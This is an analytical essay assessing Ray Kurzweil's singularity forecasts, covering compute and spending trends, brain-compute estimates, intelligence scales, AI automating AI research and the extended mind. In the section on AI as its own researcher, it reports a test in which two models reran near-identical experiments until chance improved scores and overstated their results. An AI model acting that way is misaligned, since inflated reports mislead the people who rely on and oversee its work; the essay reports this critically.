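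In the essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", the technology writer Kevin Kelly made the related complaint that the steep part of an exponential curve seems to be just ahead at every point on the curve. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he meant "singularity" to suggest a black hole's event horizon, past which it is difficult to see. This does not answer Kelly's complaint, because an event horizon surrounds the black hole at a definite place, whereas the point on an exponential curve past which people can't see moves forward as they do.

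### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in Technology Review that the singularity was not near. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long extracts from their article and Kurzweil's answer. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns only extends past rates into the future, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They also argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without much better software, which they believed required a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

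AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks down Allen's argument and identifies three routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying it without fully understanding it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts comments that he gave no measurements of progress in neuroscience or AI, so readers could not tell whether it was too slow to meet that date.

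In one of several replies, Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He argued that single inventions are likewise unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a gas is predictable due to its enormous number of molecules, whose average behaviour stays the same. Only a few companies make all the most advanced chips, and averaging over projects can't show that the average will keep rising.

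He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome holds it in only tens of millions of bytes. Its hundred trillion connections must therefore come from repeating a limited number of patterns. The genome's size does limit how much inherited design there is to discover, but a small design can still be hard to understand. Even a very short computer program can behave in ways that mathematicians fail to explain for decades.

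Kurzweil's best point, made almost in passing, was that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. AI has continued that way. Engineers improved large language models, which belong to Allen's third route, mainly by training bigger networks on more text and then on problems with checkable answers. Any brake on progress in neuroscience did not hold AI back, but it could still delay the merger, because linking a neocortex to a computer requires knowing how the neocortex works.

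### The rising cost of ideas

Economists have measured something like a brake in chip-making itself. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown by 35 percent a year. By 2014, maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field had therefore fallen 18-fold, or almost 7 percent a year.

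This counts directly against Kurzweil's second assumption. A more general version of his equation is

dA/dt = cNA<sup>φ</sup>

where A is the level of the technology, N is the number of researchers, c is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps with further progress. Kurzweil's law has φ = 1. The figures for chips imply a value of about 0.8. Past progress still helps a great deal, but not quite enough to sustain exponential growth by itself.

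The small difference has a large effect. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed from a year in which chips were improving at 35 percent a year, chips would have improved about 80-fold over the next twenty years, compared with about 1,100-fold under exponential growth. Kurzweil's model does include growing resources, but it treats them as making growth faster than exponential, whereas the chip industry needed them just to keep growth exponential.

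The result changes if computers can do the research. N would then grow along with A instead of depending on how many engineers the world can train. If N were proportional to A, the exponent would rise from 0.8 to 1.8. Any exponent above 1 gives the kind of growth that goes to infinity at a finite date, as in von Foerster's population equation. So the same data that count against Kurzweil's law as a description of the past would allow an intelligence explosion once machines could fully replace researchers. (Real research also needs chips and time for experiments, and these wouldn't automatically grow in step.)

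The economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether such an acceleration was visible in the economy. His analysis in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) depends on how easily computing can replace other things, such as labour. Suppose the price of computing falls a hundredfold relative to everything else. If substitution is easy (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5), spending on computing rises tenfold relative to other spending, and computing gradually comes to dominate the economy. If substitution is hard (an elasticity of 0.5), relative spending falls to a tenth. Computing then becomes a cheap input like salt, and growth depends on whatever is still expensive.

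Most of Nordhaus's tests counted against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was not speeding up. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the acceleration would be many decades away. Kurzweil's usual reply is that economic statistics miss most of the value of information technology, because they count a phone that replaces a roomful of older equipment only at its price. He is right about the statistics, but that doesn't explain why capital's share rose so slowly. Nordhaus's data also end before the current boom in AI investment, so the tests need repeating.

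### Chips, money and power

The computing used for AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024). Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the remaining factor of about three came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

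Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, while their cost and power demand had doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If the trend continued, the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors. By 2039, after fourteen doublings from $7 billion, the cost would be about $115 trillion, close to the world's yearly output. The trend in spending must therefore end before then, and probably long before. After that, AI's computing power could grow only about as fast as falling chip prices and economic growth allowed.

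Better algorithms also help, because they achieve the same result with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is faster than the improvement in chips, but it depends partly on spending. According to Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain came from new designs whose advantage increases with scale, and small models improved much less. If models stopped growing, some of this progress might stop too.

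AI has improved faster since late 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The newer trend is a straight line, so progress seems to have sped up once rather than kept accelerating. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

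### AI as its own researcher

Until recently, computers helped with AI research only as tools. If they now do the research themselves, the feedback Kurzweil described becomes much more direct. The leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning, and OpenAI said its overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures of activity.

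By October, agents were finishing 46 percent of delegated tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better models may not explain the whole rise, since researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Performance varied widely by task, and the same agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

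Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

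The two Anthropic figures don't obviously fit together. The 26 percent is weighted by human working time. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go 1.9 times as fast, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead, or something else, such as additional chips, would have to contribute. METR ran no controlled experiment that could separate these causes, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

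*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to devise a new training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. The testers compared the results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their reports.

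Newer models that had probably read the paper still could not fully match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one. This is one task, and the first two models are no longer the newest, but it tests a part of research that the companies' figures mostly leave out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, which it isn't in much of AI research.

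Forecasts based on tests with clear answers may therefore greatly overestimate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. The extrapolated length of task that models should complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The abilities themselves are still rising quickly and, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, getting harder to measure.

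AI almost certainly speeds up some of its own development. For Kurzweil's law to hold, each improvement would have to make the next one proportionally easier, and an intelligence explosion would require even more. A company that speeds up to 1.9 times its old pace and stays there has had a single increase. The evidence would be much stronger if that figure kept rising as the models improved while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about runaway software progress rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to improve both.

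## From computing power to a billion times more intelligence

Kurzweil got the year 2045 and the factor of a billion from one calculation, which takes up less than a page of his 2005 book. He compared the calculations per second (cps) of the world's new machines with those of all human brains. He spent little time on the difference between a ratio of calculations and a ratio of intelligence.

### The 2005 calculation

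Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second (cps). Rounding the population up to ten billion gives 10<sup>26</sup> cps for all human brains combined. He calculates the machines' total by multiplying the computing power that $1,000 will buy by the number of $1,000 purchases of computing the world will make in a year. He expected yearly spending on computing to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, enough for a billion such purchases.

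| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for $1,000 | 10<sup>17</sup> cps | 10<sup>26</sup> cps |
| Purchases of $1,000 per year | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| New computing power per year | 10<sup>26</sup> cps | 10<sup>35</sup> cps |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil did not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thought that matching all human brains would not expand human intelligence enough. He expected that by the mid-2040s a $1,000 computer would match the whole of humanity, and that the world would buy a billion of them every year. The billion is therefore just a trillion dollars of annual spending divided by $1,000 per computer. If he had expected spending to stay at $100 billion, the same method would have given him a hundred million.

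AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument and asks why the threshold should be a billion. A billion might work as an upper bound, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then. But it's unclear why that wouldn't happen in the early 2030s, when the world would be adding the equivalent of another humanity every year.

In October 2024, Kurzweil's friend Peter Diamandis asked him much the same question: if human-level AI arrives by 2029, why wait until 2045? Kurzweil answered that the 2030s would bring remarkable things, "but we have humans today", and that having more of them is different from people expanding their own minds. He reserves the word "Singularity" for an expansion so large that nobody can say what it will be like. This explains why he puts the merger later than human-level AI, but not why he expects a billionfold expansion,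 since a thousandfold one may be just as hard to imagine.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the machines made in a single year with all the brains in existence, but this makes little difference to the date. Suppose price-performance doubles every sixteen months, spending stays level and no machine ever breaks. All existing machines then have about 2.5 times the capacity of the latest year's, and counting them all would bring the date forward by less than two years.

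### Testing the date

Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> cps takes thirty doublings. For these to happen between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, price-performance would have to double every five to six months, about twice the fastest rate Kurzweil had recorded.

Kurzweil also gives a higher starting figure of 10<sup>20</sup> cps, which assumes that people will use specialised chips and borrow idle computers over the internet. This leaves twenty doublings, or one about every eight months. But it makes AI Impacts' question harder to answer, because the world would then add a thousand times the capacity of all human brains each year in the early 2030s, and Kurzweil says this would still not be the Singularity. The chapter is also inconsistent about the later figure, since a few pages earlier he expects $1,000 of computing to overtake all human brains by 2050.

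His own recent figures allow a better test. In a 2024 TED talk, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said that a new Nvidia chip did half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> cps for $1,000. From 2023 to 2045, at the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, there are 16.5 doublings:

5 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2<sup>16.5</sup> ≈ 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> cps

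A billion such purchases supply 4.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> cps, about 460 times the capacity of all human brains. The forecast of a billion times is about two million times too high, and at this pace the world would reach that level around 2073. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, Kurzweil gives a lower figure of 130 billion cps per dollar for the Google computer at the end of his chart. Starting from that figure, the capacity in 2045 would be only about 120 times that of all human brains.

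Even these figures are too high, because the chart shows the best machine of its time and the world doesn't spend its whole trillion on it. Epoch AI avoids this problem by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them.

Kurzweil's lower figure for the early 2030s has held up well. On the sixteen-month trend, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>17</sup> cps in about 2033. He was wrong to expect growth to speed up so much afterwards.

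### The reply from software

Kurzweil now also counts better software. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he said the overall gain in computation is "hardware times software". To make up the missing factor of two million by 2045, software would have to double what a given machine can do about once a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models improved faster than this, with the computing needed for a given performance halving every eight months. If that rate lasted until 2045, software would contribute a factor of more than eight billion, so the arithmetic in Kurzweil's reply works.

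It is much less convincing as a forecast. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about 12 cents in 2045 from better algorithms alone, before any fall in the price of chips. Every task needs some minimum amount of computing, and efficiency gains stop once programs reach it. For example, sorting n items by comparing them in pairs takes roughly n log<sub>2</sub> n comparisons in the worst case. In 1945, von Neumann wrote a program that comes close to this minimum, and nobody has improved on it much since. Nobody knows how far today's AI is from its minimum.

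This calculation can also count the same gain twice. Kurzweil's estimate that a computer would need 10<sup>16</sup> cps to do the work of a brain already assumes suitable software. Better software can justify either lowering that estimate or crediting the machines with more power, but not both.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil reached 10<sup>16</sup> by scaling up from small parts of the brain that engineers had imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec had studied the retina, which detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. Moravec estimated from his experience with robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second to match the retina. A brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons that do this work, so he estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10<sup>14</sup> instructions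 per second.

Lloyd Watts built software that imitates human hearing, and it needed 10<sup>11</sup> cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain uses at least 0.1 percent of its neurons for this task, which again suggests about 10<sup>14</sup> cps for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum led to an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> cps. Kurzweil then raised the figure to 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious.

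The agreement between these results is only limited evidence that they are right, because scaling up by weight or by number of neurons assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the part that researchers understand. They understand the retina and the cerebellum unusually well because both are so regular, so these regions may not be representative of the whole brain.

Copying a particular person's mind might take much more computing power. Kurzweil estimates that a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each of which can pass a signal about 200 times a second. Modelling each signal in detail takes about a thousand calculations, so he arrives at roughly 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second.

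In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, showed that the computing power needed to emulate a brain depends strongly on the level of detail. They estimated 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a model of groups of neurons, 10<sup>18</sup> for one of separately firing neurons, 10<sup>22</sup> for one that includes the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, and 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows every molecule. Most participants at the workshop behind the report expected a faithful copy to need a level of detail between separate neurons and the chemistry inside them, which would require 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second.

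For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts about the easier problem of matching what a brain can do. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second plausible, and thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough. He put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10 percent.

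Physics provides some support for a ceiling near there. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each calculation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many calculations a second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

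He also warns that his numbers don't show when a machine will match a person, because the machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to that memory, and the right software. Kurzweil's calculation covers only the computing needed to run a finished system, and training takes far more. One image-recognition network needed about a billion times as much computing to train as it needs to classify a single picture.

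Kurzweil argues that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. But his figures for the resulting delay assume that price-performance doubles every seven to ten months.

| If a brain needs more than 10<sup>16</sup> cps by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Delay with sixteen-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 8 years | 13 years |
| a million | 15 years | 27 years |
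| a billion | 21 years | 40 years |

Carlsmith's plausible range alone covers almost eighteen years of progress at the slower rate.

### Where the millionfold comes from

In 2024, Kurzweil forecast that people will have "millions of times the computational power" of their own brains. Whether the hardware trend supports this depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power he is using. His 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that matching a human takes "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10<sup>12</sup>, although this may have been a slip in a live interview.

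| Brain estimate | Number of brains that $1,000 of 2045 hardware would match |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> cps (2024 interview) | 46 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> cps (2024 book) | 460,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> cps (2005 book) | 4,600 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> cps (2005, copying a person) | about 5 |

With the 2024 book's estimate, a millionfold extension would cost about $2,200 per person. The hardware trend could therefore provide enough computing power for the new forecast, partly because Kurzweil now thinks a brain does a hundredth of the computing he estimated in 2005.

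However, not everyone could afford it. A trillion dollars divided among ten billion people is $100 each, which would buy an extension of about 46,000 times. Giving everybody a millionfold extension in a single year would cost about $22 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's current annual output.

### What the multiplier could measure

We can call one thing a billion times as great as another only on a scale where zero means none at all. Mass has such a scale, so a ten-kilogram stone is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one in any unit. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water.

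Intelligence has no agreed scale of this kind. IQ testers rank a person against others and convert the rank to a score, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The top scorer among a billion people would have an IQ of about 190. That wouldn't make her 1.9 times as intelligent as the average person, and no score would correspond to a billion times that person's intelligence.

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points each time its computer doubles in speed, although the real gain varies and shrinks as programs improve. A billionfold increase in speed would then add 1,500 points, which could take a program from 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player, to 3,000, higher than any human has reached. With a billion times the computing power, the program would have twice the rating, and under the rating formula it would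 be the favourite against its old self by about 5,600 to 1. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, the players would be no different, but the program's ratings before and after the speedup would be 2,500 and 4,000, so the second would no longer be twice the first. All these numbers describe the same improvement, and it would be odd to treat the billion as the true measure of how much better the program plays.

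Kurzweil's multiplier is most concrete in a passage from *The Singularity Is Near*, reproduced in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*. It describes 1,000 scientists who are each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and work 1,000 times faster. Multiplying these factors gives a billion. The number of scientists and their speed are easy to understand, because a thousand people thinking a thousand times faster do a million person-years of thinking in a year. But nobody can say what it means to be 1,000 times more intelligent once speed and numbers have already been counted.

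Even the easy factors don't always increase ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, though with difficulty. A crowd can search more widely than one person, but it may still miss an idea that none of its members could have.

The history of computing also gives reason to doubt that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. By Kurzweil's count in the Science Friday interview, a dollar buys about 75 quadrillion times as much computing as it did in 1939. Few people would say that today's machines are 75 quadrillion times as intelligent as a 1939 calculator, and few would know how to test such a claim.

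### What extra computing buys

Researchers have measured quite precisely how language models improve with more computing. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is a measure of how surprised it is on average by the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L fell as a power of the computing C used in training:

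L ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

With a billion times as much computing, the loss falls by a factor of 10<sup>9 × 0.05</sup>, or about 2.8.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind improved on this in 2022. They found that developers had been training models on too little text, and they added a floor E to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly. With the best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text, their results imply

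L = E + kC<sup>−0.15</sup>

where k is a constant. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the data in 2024 and got an exponent nearer to 0.18.

By this formula, DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 was the floor. A billion times as much computing would cut the remaining 0.25 to about 0.01, lowering the total loss by only 12 percent. The model's uncertainty would fall from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 5.5. Training at that scale would also take tens of thousands of times as much text, far more than the internet holds. The formula was fitted to much smaller models, so it can't be trusted across nine powers of ten, but it does show that an increase in computing power can't be assumed to bring a proportional increase in anything else.

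A small fall in loss can make a very large practical difference. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete about one proof in 38,000. At 99 percent it completes more than a third of them, and at 99.9 percent about nine in ten. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but it has gone from useless to very useful for someone who wants proofs.

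This is one explanation for what Jason Wei and colleagues called "emergent abilities" in 2022. Small models did no better than chance on certain tasks, and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly when researchers gave partial credit. Both accounts can be right, because partial credit is better for forecasting, but people who use a proof or a bridge design need all of it to be correct.

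Extra computing can therefore bring enormous new abilities without multiplying intelligence by any particular number. Kurzweil could drop the claim of a billionfold increase and keep most of what he cares about. He would then have to name the abilities he expects and explain why they would arrive in 2045.

### Proportional growth

The philosopher David Chalmers looked for an argument that doesn't depend on computing power. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he put Good's idea of machines that design better machines into a stricter form. The argument's central premise is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, it can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 218 rounds, the latest machine would be a billion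 times as intelligent as the original designers.

If returns diminish, the machines could keep improving forever and still gain little. If the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, the machines never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

Chalmers knew that a scale for intelligence was a problem. He suggested that the argument could use any capacity that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, provided that it correlates with other abilities we care about. This improves on Kurzweil's version because it doesn't need a single number for intelligence. But the chosen capacity still needs a scale on which "proportionate" has a meaning, and someone has to show that the premise is true of that capacity.

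Chalmers thought diminishing returns were possible but unlikely. He argued that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is weak support for his premise, because it may show only that designing a computer takes a certain minimum of ability, which Turing had. Returns could still diminish quickly above that minimum.

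The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we should not expect intelligence to keep growing in this way. He is mainly answering Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, but Kurzweil's billionfold increase also requires some quantity to double thirty times. Thorstad thinks growth on this scale is so rare that its defenders need strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in chip-making. He also expects the slowest part of the research process to hold back the rest, so that automating 90 percent of the work would speed research up at most tenfold.

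He also argues that exponential growth in computing produces much slower growth in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, who found that programs for tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting needed exponentially more computing to improve by equal steps. OpenAI's charts showed a similar pattern when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, with scores in a mathematics competition rising by roughly equal amounts each time the computing was multiplied.

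This last argument has the same weakness as Kurzweil's billionfold figure, because whether growth is slow or fast depends on the scale. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year improves steadily by its rating, but its odds of beating the original version grow exponentially. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, Thorstad can't show that it grows slowly any more than Kurzweil can show that it grows fast.

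Thorstad also points out that growth runs into limits on resources. Kurzweil has a good reply on the physics. He cites the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, and Kurzweil thinks that even a practical version that stays cool could reach 10<sup>42</sup>. He estimates that a brain, which weighs little more, performs 10<sup>16</sup>. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and a shortage of electricity or money could stop the growth long before physical limits do.

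Thorstad's other points are harder to answer. The best reply to his point that ideas are getting harder to find is that machines could supply researchers much faster than universities do, but a billion fast researchers would still have to wait for experimental results. Whether these machines would keep improving their successors depends on how good a training method a model can devise with a fixed amount of chip time, which can be measured directly. Epoch AI's recent test of two models is an early measurement of this ability. If researchers repeated the test on unseen problems with each new generation of models, they would learn more about proportional growth than they can from more data on computing prices.

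## Effective intelligence: what a person can do with a machine

The lack of a scale for intelligence matters less if we measure what people get done. Kurzweil's 2017 phrase "effective intelligence" makes this possible because it covers whatever a person can accomplish with all the aids at hand. A surveyor who needs an hour to work through a page of sums by hand, but a minute with a calculator, is sixty times as effective at that job with the calculator, whether or not it has made her cleverer. The ratio differs from task to task, and it is undefined for a task she could never have done alone, because the unaided figure is zero.

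Multiplying intelligence also means more than increasing it. Suppose one person is twice as able as another and both get the same machine. If the machine multiplies their abilities, the abler person will still get twice as much done. If it instead adds a million times the weaker person's ability to each, their totals are 1,000,001 and 1,000,002, a difference too small to notice. Kurzweil's 2024 picture, in which the brain supplies about a millionth of a person's capacity, is a sum of this kind. And if both people do best by accepting whatever the machine produces, they will get identical results. So it matters a great deal whether a person with a machine does better than the machine alone.

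### Amplifiers

The idea is much older than Kurzweil's books. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, described an amplifier of intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot of it. One of his examples was a truck's power steering, in which the driver supplies just enough force to move a valve and the engine turns the wheels. Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and that selection can be measured. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or 10 bits, and picking one out of a billion takes about 30. If a chemist chooses one of 1,024 screening rules and a machine uses it to pick one molecule out of a billion, she has put in 10 bits of selection and got out about 30.

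Bits have a true zero, so on this scale a machine can triple someone's intelligence. But a clerk who finds one name in a directory of a billion has also made a 30-bit selection, and nobody would call that a feat of intellect. The comparison with power steering is also imperfect, because power steering doesn't strengthen the driver's arms. It makes arm strength matter less and leaves the driver to choose the road.

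The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs so that he could compare them. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the "routinizable work". But getting an answer from a computer took too long for such a partnership. A commander who wanted a computer's help in a battle, he wrote, would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer and wait until next week for 47 seconds of calculation.

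Licklider expected the partnership to end because he thought machines would eventually dominate thinking by themselves. He cited an Air Force estimate that they would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years to use the symbiosis, though he added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500". Kurzweil shares his enthusiasm for closely coupling people with machines but expects the partnership to be permanent.

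Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, came closest to Kurzweil's phrase. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he wanted to raise "the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being". He treated a person and the language, tools and methods they have learned to use as one system. To show how much depends on the tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. Their writing became slow and clumsy, and he suggested that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ideas. By the same reasoning, a better tool could make people more effective.

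Engelbart accepted Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" but said that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system. On this view, the system can become far more intelligent while the person in it stays the same. Engelbart also pointed out that everybody acts on the world through "limited motor channels" and learns about it through limited senses. Kurzweil wants implants because a faster machine does not widen those channels.

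Vinge argued in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence might be the easier route to a singularity, because it starts from something that already works. He thought this was already under way, though most of the developers involved hadn't noticed. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out whether a person and a strong program could play better than the program alone.

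### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that some tools are part of the mind, because a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count outside it. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the notebook entry does for him what her memory does for her.

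They did not mean that every reference book belongs to the mind of its owner. Otto's notebook qualifies because:

- he always has it with him
- he can get at the information easily
- he trusts what he finds there automatically
- he accepted each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook

They were less sure that the last condition was necessary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that depending on something, however closely, doesn't make it part of oneself. A diver depends on an air tank for every breath, but the tank isn't part of her lungs. Robert Rupert added that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they thought of it themselves than if they read it, whereas a notebook stores both equally well. Defenders of the extended mind answer that such details can't be essential, since a Martian whose memory worked differently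 would still have a memory. The dispute is about how similar two processes must be to count as the same kind of thing, and experiments are unlikely to settle it.

Kurzweil often says that phones already extend our minds. A phone's address book meets all four of Otto's conditions, and a map of one's home town comes close. A chatbot's answer to a new question meets only the first two, because the user has never seen it before and would be unwise to trust it automatically. The features that add the most to a mind therefore qualify least as parts of it. The address book adds rather little, as does Otto's notebook, which gives him only what Inga already had in memory.

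In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark still holds that people have always been hybrids of brains and tools, and he thinks much of the alarm about AI repeats Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory. He now puts more weight on judgment, because people who think with generative AI have to learn when to rely on it. One of his hopeful examples is a study of Go by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They found that the players' decisions became better and more original after a program had beaten the best humans. The players made those moves without a computer, so studying the program had improved their unaided play.

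### The rise and fall of the chess team

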